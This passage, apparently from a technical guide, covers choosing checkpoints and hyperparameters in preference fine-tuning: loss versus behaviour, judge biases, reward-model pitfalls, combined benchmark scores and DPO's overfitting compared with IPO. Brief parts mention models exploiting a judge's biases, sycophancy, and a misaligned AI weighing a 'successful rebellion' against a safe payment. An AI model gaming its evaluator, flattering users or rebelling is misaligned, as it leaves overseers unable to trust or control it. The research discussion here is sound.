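To test whether distance from the reference model was responsible, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a factor γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, setting it to 0 removes the reference's influence, and values above 1 strengthen that influence. They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. When γ was large, win rate moved together with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. When γ was small, the weights moved further from their starting point and the two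 measures diverged. This supports the idea that measures based on held-out pairs are most informative early in training and in runs that keep the model close to the reference. The evidence covers one dataset, and the win rates came from training prompts.

They also measured the ranking accuracy of four finished chat models on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset. Zephyr 7B, Tülu 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raised the figures only to 53% or 54%. All four are working chat models, so a model can evidently write acceptable responses while ranking responses from other sources no better than chance.

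### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the example responses. One might expect it to predict behaviour better, since the examples usually show the target behaviour directly.

Researchers noticed early that the model with the lowest validation loss does not always give the best responses. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites the papers on InstructGPT (2022) and LIMA (2023), two early models trained to follow instructions, for this observation. LIMA's developers chose checkpoints by the quality of responses to held-out prompts.

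Kaur and colleagues report full results for one such run. They trained Mistral-7B on 4,000 synthetic examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. For every checkpoint, they computed the loss on 100 held-out examples and had the model answer the prompts from those examples. A judge model compared these answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows six of the 15 checkpoints. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning they are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

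| Epoch | Held-out loss | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

The checkpoint with the lowest loss, from epoch 2, had a win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The checkpoint with the best win rate on the held-out prompts, from epoch 11, reached 29.77%. Over all 15 checkpoints, the rank correlation between loss and AlpacaEval win rate was about +0.77, meaning that checkpoints with higher loss tended to have higher win rates.

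A loss of 1.18 corresponds to a typical probability of about 31% for each token of the held-out responses, and a loss of 2.19 to about 11%. The model had become much less likely to write those exact responses, even though its own responses had improved. Prompts of this kind have many good answers, and as a model puts more probability on its own way of answering, it puts less on other people's wording.

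The run also shows that a developer can track behaviour during training with a modest amount of extra evaluation. Kaur and colleagues came close to monitoring the win rate during training by using 100 prompts per saved checkpoint, although Barla and colleagues write that such monitoring is impossible. Judging all 15 checkpoints took slightly less than twice as many calls to the judge model as one evaluation on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

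Choosing by loss does less harm in other cases. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by using search tools. They prepared several versions of the training data by removing or merging steps in the recorded examples. For three of these versions, they compared four checkpoints by average accuracy on four benchmarks.

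| Training data | Step 200 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,396 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end steps removed | 47.9% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 45.1% |
| Parallel steps also merged | 47.7% | 47.7% | 47.9% | 48.1% |
| More steps merged | 46.6% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.6% |

The validation loss reached its minimum near step 600 in all three runs and then rose. For the first version of the data, accuracy also peaked at step 600 and was 4.9 percentage points lower by the end of training. For the other two, accuracy was highest at the final step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that loss no longer tracked accuracy and advise choosing checkpoints by accuracy for data of this kind.

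The separation is small, though. Stopping at step 600 would have lowered the average score by 0.4 points in the second run and about 0.7 in the third. The benchmarks together contain 1,101 questions, which gives each average a standard error of about 1.4 points, so differences of this size could easily be chance. In the only run where the choice of checkpoint clearly mattered, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was also the best of the four.

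### Where supervised loss does predict quality

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) gives the best evidence in favour of validation loss. It uses four datasets from commercial customers, on security, leasing, customer support and documentation. For each task, the researchers had built an evaluation with the customer, usually a set of instructions for a judge model.

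Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from each dataset for one epoch, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The runs used both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This produced 224 models. Each model answered 200 test prompts from its own task, and the answers were scored with that task's evaluation.

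Lower loss went with higher quality in all four combinations of model and training method. The rank correlations ranged from 0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to 0.88 for LoRA on the same model. When O'Neill and colleagues looked at each dataset separately, 14 of the 16 correlations had the expected sign. The other two were close to zero, and in both cases the eight configurations had very similar losses.

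These correlations are far higher than the ones for DPO, probably partly because of the data. To create each training example, O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft an answer, graded it with the task's evaluation and had the model revise it until it passed. Every response in the validation set was therefore good by the standard they later used to judge the models. A model that gives such responses a high probability is likely to write responses that score well too. Ordinary SFT data contains weaker and less consistent answers, and preference data includes responses that the model is supposed to avoid.

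The wide range of settings probably helped too, because configurations are easier to rank when some are far worse than others, as in the wide DPO search. The LoRA runs covered a hundredfold range of learning rates, including some clearly bad ones, and four models from the highest rates were left out because their output did not end properly. Among runs with similar losses, the correlations were near zero, which suggests that loss is much less useful for choosing between the last few good candidates.

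One epoch is also too short for much overfitting. When O'Neill and colleagues trained for longer in a separate experiment, validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Judged quality did not improve after that, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Stopping at the lowest loss would have been sensible there, but in Kaur and colleagues' run it would have lost almost half of the final win rate.

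The learning rate may explain part of this difference. Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while O'Neill and colleagues found that about 3 × 10⁻⁵ worked best for full fine-tuning of their models. At the lower rate, and with only about 125 updates in the first two epochs, the Mistral model may have needed more training. The tasks also differed. Kaur and colleagues were teaching a base model to hold general conversations, where many answers are acceptable, while the commercial tasks were much narrower.

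Even under these favourable conditions, loss worked only for comparing versions of the same model. Before any fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss and quality of nine base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Within each family, lower loss went with better answers. On some tasks, however, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but received lower scores from the judge, so a developer who used loss to choose between the families could have picked the weaker model.

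### Reward models

Developers who use RLHF may face a similar choice one step earlier, when they have trained several reward models and want to know which one will produce the best language model. They usually compare the reward models by held-out accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher. Measuring this takes little compute, whereas a reinforcement learning run for every reward model would take a lot.

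A reward model with high accuracy can still lead to a poor result, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. Suppose a reference model writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1.0 and 0, and another scores them 0.1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.1, the optimal model writes the better response more than 99.9% of the time with the first set of scores, but only 73% of the time with the second. A developer can correct the overall scale by changing β, but this does not help if the scale varies from one kind of prompt to another.

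Held-out pairs also contain few examples of responses that are rare at the start of training. Reinforcement learning can make those responses common if the reward model scores them too highly. In an invented example, the reference model writes response A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% and C 1%. Everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and the held-out pairs consist of different responses sampled from the reference model. The first reward model gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0.5 and C, by mistake, a score of 3. The second always gives C a score of 0, but on 30% of prompts it swaps the scores of A and B. The table shows the best possible model under the RLHF objective with β = 0.5.

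| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 96% | 71% |
| Probability of A after training | 40% | 59% |
| Probability of B after training | 15% | 41% |
| Probability of C after training | 45% | 0.2% |

The first reward model is far more accurate, with a single error that affects only about 4% of the held-out pairs. But the language model trained on it gives the worst response almost half the time.

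Barla and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of how well the data covers a model's responses. RLHF and DPO both treat an estimated reward as if it were exact, so they can favour a response whose estimated reward is high only because the data says little about it. For a model π and data whose responses come from a distribution π_data, they measure coverage with

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

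A large coefficient means that the model often writes responses that are rare in the data. One of their simulations has a single prompt and three possible responses, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second response is the best. The coefficient is 1/0.93, or about 1.1, for a model that always gives the second response, and 1/0.03, or about 33, for one that always gives the third.

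The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any possible model, here 33, even though the best model is very well covered. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which they all assign high probability. In a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and responses, they proved that PEPO's guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the model one hopes to match. PEPO did better than DPO in the simulation. In their experiments on language models, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when they combined enough models, while DPO's fell.

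Experiments with DPO also suggest that accuracy on preference pairs predicts behaviour poorly. *Preference learning made easy* cites earlier work in which reward accuracy and ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Mahadik and colleagues found that reward accuracy on the training pairs stopped predicting benchmark scores for models above 1.7 billion parameters. These results are only indirect evidence about RLHF, where a separate reward model scores new responses throughout training.

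A developer can make held-out accuracy more relevant by measuring it on new pairs collected after a short reinforcement learning run. The partly trained language model writes the responses, and human raters compare them. In the invented case above, response C would be common by then, and the first reward model's accuracy on the new pairs would drop sharply.

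## Choosing a behavioural measure to select on

A behavioural measure scores what a model writes. To build one, a developer collects prompts on which the target behaviour can show itself, has each candidate model answer them, scores every response and takes the average:

$$S(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim m(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

Here m is the candidate model, x_i a prompt, y_i the model's response and s the scoring rule. The rule might be a judge model's verdict, a reward model's score, or a check for a correct answer or a refusal. The prompts matter as much as the rule, so a model for customer support should be tested on messages like those customers send, with the system prompt and sampling settings it will have in use.

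The prompts also have to be hard enough to separate good candidates. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tuned eight preference-training losses and compared the resulting models. In summarising forum posts, seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 posts the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could not rank these seven. On AlpacaEval 2, which has more varied prompts, two groups of the same losses differed by 5.1 points on average with an 8-billion-parameter model.

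### Win rate under a judge model

Win rate suits broad targets such as helpfulness, where no single answer is correct. The result depends on the comparison model and on the order in which the judge sees the responses, and the four chat benchmarks that Mahadik and colleagues used differ in both:

| Benchmark | Compared with | Order of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | The SFT model | Both orders |
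| MT-Bench | The SFT model | Trained model always first |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4's responses | Random |
| Elo | A pool of models from LMArena, a public ranking | Both orders |

Evaluation takes more computation as the number of candidates grows. Testing 50 models on 500 prompts requires 25,000 responses, and judging each comparison in both orders requires 50,000 calls to the judge. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, evaluation took 29% of the computing time, or 3,395 of 11,849 GPU-hours. That figure covers all eleven benchmarks, two judges and many intermediate checkpoints.

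*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines position bias, one of several known biases in judge models, as a tendency to favour a response for its place in the order rather than its quality. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 30% of prompts and judges fairly on the rest. If the candidate always comes first, a true win rate of 50% is measured as 65%, and a true 60% as 72%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. Judging both orders and averaging gives 50% and 57%, which removes the inflation but not the shrinkage. Randomising the order gives the same result on average with half the judge calls, but adds noise. A fixed order, as in MT-Bench, therefore distorts a reported win rate more than a ranking of candidates.

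Length bias is a greater danger in selection than position bias, because candidates can differ in length while their position stays the same. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes judges that score longer responses higher even when the extra text adds no substance. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this bias stronger than position bias in judges that handle both images and text. A configuration can therefore rank higher merely by making responses longer.

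The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the prompt's difficulty and the difference in length. It then recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. As a simplified example, a win rate of 60% is 0.405 in log-odds. If the regression attributes 0.3 of that to length, 0.105 remains, which is a win rate of about 52.6%.

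This correction can change which model looks best. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with ORPO, a loss that uses no reference model, on the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.0% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| ORPO | 17.8% | 24.1% | 15.3% |

DPO has the higher raw win rate and ORPO the higher length-corrected one, but the AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about 0.8 to 1.2 points, so chance could account for either lead. The correction also treats all extra length as worthless, although some prompts need long answers, and it doesn't remove the judge's other preferences, such as a liking for a certain tone. A developer should log the average response length of every candidate and be suspicious of a winner whose responses are also much longer than the others'.

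A judge may also favour its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure because the judge's own text may really be better. The bias can extend to other models from the judge's family. When all the candidates come from one base model, a family bias raises their scores by similar amounts, so it mostly leaves the ranking unchanged. But it still favours any candidates that have moved closer to the judge's style than the others, which can easily happen when the judge or a related model wrote or labelled the preference pairs. The simplest check is to add a second judge from another family. Judges should not see which model wrote each response.

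*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained against a judge can learn to exploit its biases instead of improving. Picking the best of 198 candidates by a judge's verdict carries a weaker form of this risk, because the selection favours whatever the judge overrates even though no candidate trains on the verdicts.

### A reward model's score on new responses

A reward model can replace the judge. It scores each response separately, so it has no position bias. It also needs only one pass per response and always gives the same response the same score.

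In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models with several variants of DPO, had each model answer 500 development prompts, and scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. For each variant, they kept the hyperparameter configuration with the highest average lead in score over an ordinary DPO model. They then compared the variants on separate sets of 400 and 800 prompts.

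Reward scores can be summarised as an average lead or as a win rate, and the two can favour different models. On the 400 prompts, one variant won only 47.25% of comparisons with DPO, yet its average score was 0.119 higher, so its wins must have been larger on average than its losses. An average suits a developer who cares about large improvements, but a few extreme scores can dominate it, and a reward difference of a given size may not mean the same thing on every prompt.

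Results under a reward model may also fail to hold under a judge. With 8-billion-parameter models, SimPO, a loss that averages log-probabilities over the length of the response, won 58.94% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts when the reward model scored them. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, SimPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 15.30%, slightly below DPO's 16.39%. Khorasani and colleagues' best method beat DPO on both tests, with 65.31% on the first and 21.62% on the second. The two tests also used different prompts and comparison models, so the change of scorer may not explain the reversal between SimPO and DPO.

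The main weakness of a reward model is that its errors are systematic. If it overrates some kind of response, every candidate that produces more of that kind scores higher than it should. Response length is worth logging here too, although Skywork's scores did not simply rise with length. One variant wrote responses more than twice as long as DPO's and won under 9% of comparisons. Using the reward model that labelled the training pairs is particularly risky, because the selection then repeats any mistakes in the labels.

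### Fixed-answer benchmarks

Fixed-answer benchmarks need no judge, and anyone can reproduce the scores. They suit targets such as mathematical accuracy, and they can reveal whether preference fine-tuning has damaged abilities the model already had.

Many of these tests do not score text that the model writes. In five of Mahadik and colleagues' seven, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to a list of possible answers. These five, which include the science, common-sense and truthfulness tests, are therefore off-policy measures, like validation loss. Only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, score text that the model generates. IFEval is also the only one of the seven that presents its prompts in the model's chat format.

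These benchmarks do not measure tone, clarity or judgement. A model can pass a test that asks for three paragraphs even if the paragraphs are useless, and it can score well on questions that leaked into its training data. Some benchmarks are also small. The GPQA set of graduate-level science questions has 198 items, so an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which may be larger than the real differences between configurations.

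### Direct tests of the trained trait

When the target is a specific trait, the developer can measure how often it appears. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) inserts a user's preferred answer into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the model picks it. Scoring is automatic and takes little compute. For traits without a correct answer, a judge can compare responses on the trait alone. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), GPT-4o sees a trained model's response and the same model's response from before DPO, in random order. It writes a one-sentence comparison, then picks the more "harmless" or the more "human-like" response.

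A model can easily pass a direct test by overdoing the trait. A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones, and a model that contradicts every user is never sycophantic. The remedy is to add a second test that such a model would fail, for example a set of harmless requests it should answer.

*FIGS* (2026) pairs a sycophancy test with a test of whether the model still gives users the validation they deserve. It changed the system prompts of four models without training them. With the original prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of cases. A strictly factual prompt reduced this to about 7%, but the model then failed the validation test in 41.8% of cases. With a warmer prompt that kept the same rules about holding a position under pressure, the rates were 24.9% and about 1%. Ranking the prompts by sycophancy alone would favour the factual one for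 all four models. Choosing among DPO candidates that suppress a trait to different degrees could involve the same trade-off.

### Human comparison

Human judgment is the natural standard when the aim is to please or help people, but people's time is expensive. If one comparison takes a minute, ranking 50 candidates on 500 prompts takes about 417 hours. People can also favour long or confident answers, and non-experts may miss errors in technical answers.

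For most projects, human comparison is more useful for checking an automatic measure and for deciding between a few finalists. Mahadik and colleagues recommend targeted human assessment before important deployment decisions when two judges rank the configurations differently. To check a judge, the developer has people compare a few hundred pairs of candidate responses and counts how often the judge agrees with them. The developer should count agreement separately for pairs in which people chose the longer response and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. A judge with 80% agreement overall could have 95% on the first group and 65% on the second, and selecting with it would favour longer responses.

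### Agreement between benchmarks and between judges

If several measures of the same thing rank the candidates in a similar order, the choice among them matters less. Mahadik and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every two chat benchmarks and averaged the results, then did the same for the fixed-answer benchmarks. They also scored the chat responses with two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, and compared the resulting overall chat rankings of the nine configurations tested at every size.

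| Model size (parameters) | Between chat benchmarks | Between fixed-answer benchmarks | Between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Every pair of chat benchmarks correlated positively at every model size. Among the fixed-answer benchmarks, some pairs had strong positive correlations and others strong negative ones, so a configuration that was good for one ability was often bad for another. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback as the training data, the chat benchmarks again had higher average correlations, from 0.39 to 0.62. The difference was small at 8 billion parameters, where the fixed-answer benchmarks averaged 0.53.

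The two judges agreed less on single benchmarks than on the average of all four. At 14 billion parameters, their MT-Bench rankings correlated at only 0.45. Averaging several benchmarks therefore reduces the effect of each judge's peculiarities. At 0.6 billion parameters, the judges did not agree well even on the average, possibly because the candidates' responses were too similar to tell apart. Very small models may therefore be poor choices for testing settings meant for a larger one.

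Chat benchmarks can also disagree on larger models. With Llama 3.1-8B, the rankings from Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval's correlations with them ranged from −0.17 to −0.42. AlpacaEval had agreed with them on two smaller Llama models. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's format may be responsible, since its judge outputs a single token without giving reasons, but they did not test this. Dropping AlpacaEval did not change the best configuration, though a developer who relied on it alone could have chosen a different one.

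High agreement among the chat benchmarks does not prove that they measure quality, because all four rely on judge models, which can share a bias. Suppose that response quality accounts for 20% of the variation in each benchmark's scores, response length for 60% and independent noise for 20%, and that length and quality are unrelated. Any two of the benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8, but each has a correlation of only about 0.45 with quality. The fixed-answer benchmarks may also be accurate despite their low agreement. Mahadik and colleagues chose them to cover different abilities, and a test of mathematics can be accurate without matching a test of common sense.

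### How the measure decides the winner

At every model size, the configuration with the best average chat score was different from the one with the best average fixed-answer score. The table gives their learning rates.

| Model size (parameters) | Best for chat | Best for fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
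| 8 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two learning rates differ by a factor of five at 4 billion parameters and a factor of ten at the two largest sizes. At 4 and 8 billion, the best rate for chat was also the lowest one tested, so the true gap could be wider. Which of these models to keep depends on what the model is for, so more searching would not settle the choice.

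### Standardised averages

When a developer cares about several measures, the usual shortcut is a standardised average, like the ones Mahadik and colleagues used for their groups of benchmarks:

$$z_{i,b} = \frac{x_{i,b} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}, \qquad Z_i = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G} z_{i,b}$$

x is the score of configuration i on benchmark b, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that benchmark's scores across all configurations, and G is the group of benchmarks. The conversion gives every benchmark the same spread, whether the differences between configurations' scores are large or trivial. The invented example below has one chat benchmark and one fixed-answer benchmark.

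| Configuration | Win rate | Accuracy | Z for A, B and C | Z with D included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62.0% | 0 | −0.39 |
| B | 50% | 61.5% | 0 | 0.29 |
| C | 60% | 61.0% | 0 | 0.97 |
| D | 50% | 41.0% | | −0.87 |

Among A, B and C, a gain of 20 points in win rate exactly cancels a loss of one point in accuracy, so the three configurations tie. Adding D, a failed run, widens the spread in accuracy so much that the one-point loss has little effect on the average, and C wins clearly. A failed run can therefore change which of the other configurations has the highest standardised average.

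The weight given to each group of benchmarks can also change which configuration wins. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ scored best on Mahadik and colleagues' average over all eleven benchmarks, but 1 × 10⁻⁶ scored best when the chat and fixed-answer groups had equal weight. To test how much a winner depended on the choice of benchmarks, they repeatedly drew new sets from each group, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the averages for nine configurations. The original chat winner came first in 52% to 94% of the draws, depending on model size, and the winner over all eleven in 48% to 71%. A configuration picked at random would come first in about 11% of draws.

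### Pareto frontiers and KL divergence

A Pareto frontier keeps the measures separate. A configuration is on the frontier if no other configuration is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the example above, A, B and C are on the frontier and D is not, since B has the same win rate and higher accuracy. The frontier excludes configurations like D and shows how much the developer would lose on one measure by gaining on another, but the developer still has to choose among the rest.

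Choosing from the Pareto frontier works best with two or three measures. With eleven unrelated measures, the chance that one configuration beats another on all of them is 1 in 2,048, so each of 18 configurations would have a more than 99% chance of being on the frontier.

Quality is often measured alongside KL divergence from the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with at least six values of β for each loss, trying several learning rates for most values. They kept the best learning rate for each β and plotted AlpacaEval win rate against KL divergence. Estimating the divergence takes little extra work because it can use the responses already generated for the win-rate test.

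KL divergence is useful because no set of benchmarks covers everything a model can do. If two candidates have the same win rate, the one that has moved less from the reference is more likely to have kept its other behaviour. But the divergence does not show what has changed. Training a model to open every response with a greeting that the reference would write once in a thousand times adds about 6.9 to the divergence. Raising the probability of a harmful response from 1% to 99% on one prompt in a hundred adds only about 0.045, so a limit on KL divergence that rules out the greeting could still allow the harmful change.

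### Maximising one measure with limits on the others

Many developers have one main aim and a list of things they do not want to lose. They can select the candidate with the highest score on the main measure, provided that it stays within a set distance of the starting model on each of the others:

$$\max_m\; S(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(m) \ge R_k(\text{SFT}) - \delta_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

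R_k is the score on the k-th secondary measure and δ_k is the largest acceptable drop. If the SFT model in the example had an accuracy of 62% and the limit was two points, the rule would select C whether or not the search included D. The result does not depend on the spread of scores among the candidates, and the developer has to state explicitly how much accuracy they would give up for a higher win rate. Mahadik and colleagues give similar advice for conversational models. They recommend selecting on several chat benchmarks together and checking each fixed-answer benchmark separately for regressions.

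The limits have to allow for noise. A limit of one point on GPQA would reject many good models by chance. Using many limits at once also makes chance rejections more likely. If seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of rejecting a model that has lost nothing, about 30% of such models would fail at least one.

### Narrow alignment traits

Alignment training often targets one trait, such as resistance to sycophancy or caution about risk, using preference pairs from a narrow set of situations. The developer usually wants the trait to appear in other situations too. A test on prompts like the training prompts cannot measure whether it does, and may favour a configuration that has only learned the format.

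A test can show generalisation only across the ways its prompts differ from the training data. The sycophancy experiment in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which included DPO among its methods, used three sets of questions for training and a fourth, MMLU, for testing. The MMLU test covers new subjects but keeps the multiple-choice format and the user who states a wrong preference, so success on it would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations like those in *FIGS*. The experiment also measured accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions, so any loss of ability would show up alongside the change in sycophancy.

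In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), DPO made models more risk-seeking, and according to the project page the change carried over to financial decisions outside the training set. The change was strongest in the areas closest to the training data. On a questionnaire covering several kinds of risk, financial attitudes changed the most. A single average over all the areas would hide this pattern, so a trait should have separate scores for prompts close to the training data and prompts far from it.

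Developers cannot stage the situations in which some traits matter most. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system with this trait might choose a modest, reliable payment over a small chance of a successful rebellion. Developers can train on small gambles, but the trait matters most when the stakes are enormous. The nearest available test is to ask the model hypothetical questions about very large sums, but its answers may not match what it would do.

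A trait should also persist when the model is told to drop it. *Open Character Training* (2025) tested trained personas on 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training, with added instructions to break character. A classifier then checked whether the persona was still recognisable. Personas from character training were more robust than those from a system prompt, which often gave way to a generic assistant style. Two candidates with equal scores on ordinary prompts could differ widely on a test like this.

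Training for a narrow purpose can also change behaviour elsewhere. *Selective Generalization* plots performance on a narrow task against general alignment for Qwen3-8B. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower. Adding a small set of helpful, honest and harmless examples to the training data did not improve general alignment. Giving those examples more weight improved it but reduced task performance. A KL penalty and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers gave the best combinations of alignment and task performance.

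Researchers sometimes select checkpoints by loss instead of by the trait itself. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) trained DPO baselines on seven preference datasets of about 1,000 pairs each, using the same hyperparameters, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Loss predicts behaviour poorly, so these baselines may be weaker than the best DPO could do. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically compared how well preference-tuning methods carry over to new domains. Evidence from other kinds of training is more encouraging. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits in many domains improved alignment on unfamiliar tests, though that training covered far more situations than a narrow set of preference pairs.

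A developer who wants a trait to carry over to new kinds of prompts should select hyperparameters and checkpoints on prompts that differ from the training data, and keep a third kind for the final test. For example, if the training data consists of sycophancy pairs built from factual questions, the developer could use feedback on users' essays for selection and long arguments about personal decisions for the test. If essay feedback were used for both, the final score would show only that the trait had carried over to essay feedback.

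## Small preference datasets and overfitting

Preference datasets for a narrow trait are often small. Tang's customer-service agent learned from 161 pairs, and the baselines in *Towards Spec Learning* from about 1,000 each. A model with billions of weights can fit that many pairs almost perfectly, including any mislabelled ones, and the DPO loss itself does little to prevent this. A small dataset also leaves few pairs for checking whether the model generalises.

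### One label per pair

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the weakness of the DPO loss to how datasets record preferences. Suppose four out of five people prefer response A to response B. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal margin is then about 14. But a single label records only which response won. If that is A, as it usually will be, the observed preference for A is 100%. Even with three raters, all three will choose A 51% of the time.

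When response A is preferred to response B in every observed comparison, the DPO loss has no minimum, and the ideal model never writes B. The KL penalty that β is supposed to represent does not change this, whatever the value of β.

The cause is that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose maximising the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting method is identity preference optimisation (IPO), and its loss for one pair is

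$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where m is the margin. The table shows both losses for a single pair.

| Margin | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.474 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.007 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 225 | 380.25 |

In the DPO columns, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In the IPO columns, it reaches zero at a margin of 5 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1, then rises, so overshooting the target increases the loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount. If a reference model writes A and B equally often, the ideal IPO model writes A 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1 and 62% of the time with β = 1, while the ideal DPO model writes A every time with either β.

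IPO is also less sensitive than DPO to datasets that leave out disagreement between raters. If 80% of raters preferred response A and the dataset recorded this, IPO's best margin at β = 0.1 would be 3. A single label makes the preference look unanimous, which raises IPO's best margin to 5 and DPO's from about 14 to infinity.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a problem that had three possible responses, with each pair compared once. After 18,000 updates, the DPO policy always produced the response that had won both its comparisons, regardless of β. The IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They also found that DPO drives a response's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison, and in a dataset with one pair per prompt, no rejected response wins one.

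Training stops long before the margin becomes infinite, so β still matters in practice. With plain gradient descent on one pair, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, divided by β. In a large dataset, similar pairs with opposite labels also limit each other's margins. A small dataset has fewer such pairs, so the model can more easily fit every pair. All the gradients then shrink together, but Adam, the optimiser most developers use, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. This partly cancels the shrinkage, so the margins grow faster than they would under plain gradient descent.

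One-sided labels may harm RLHF less. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest this is because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap between its scores finite.

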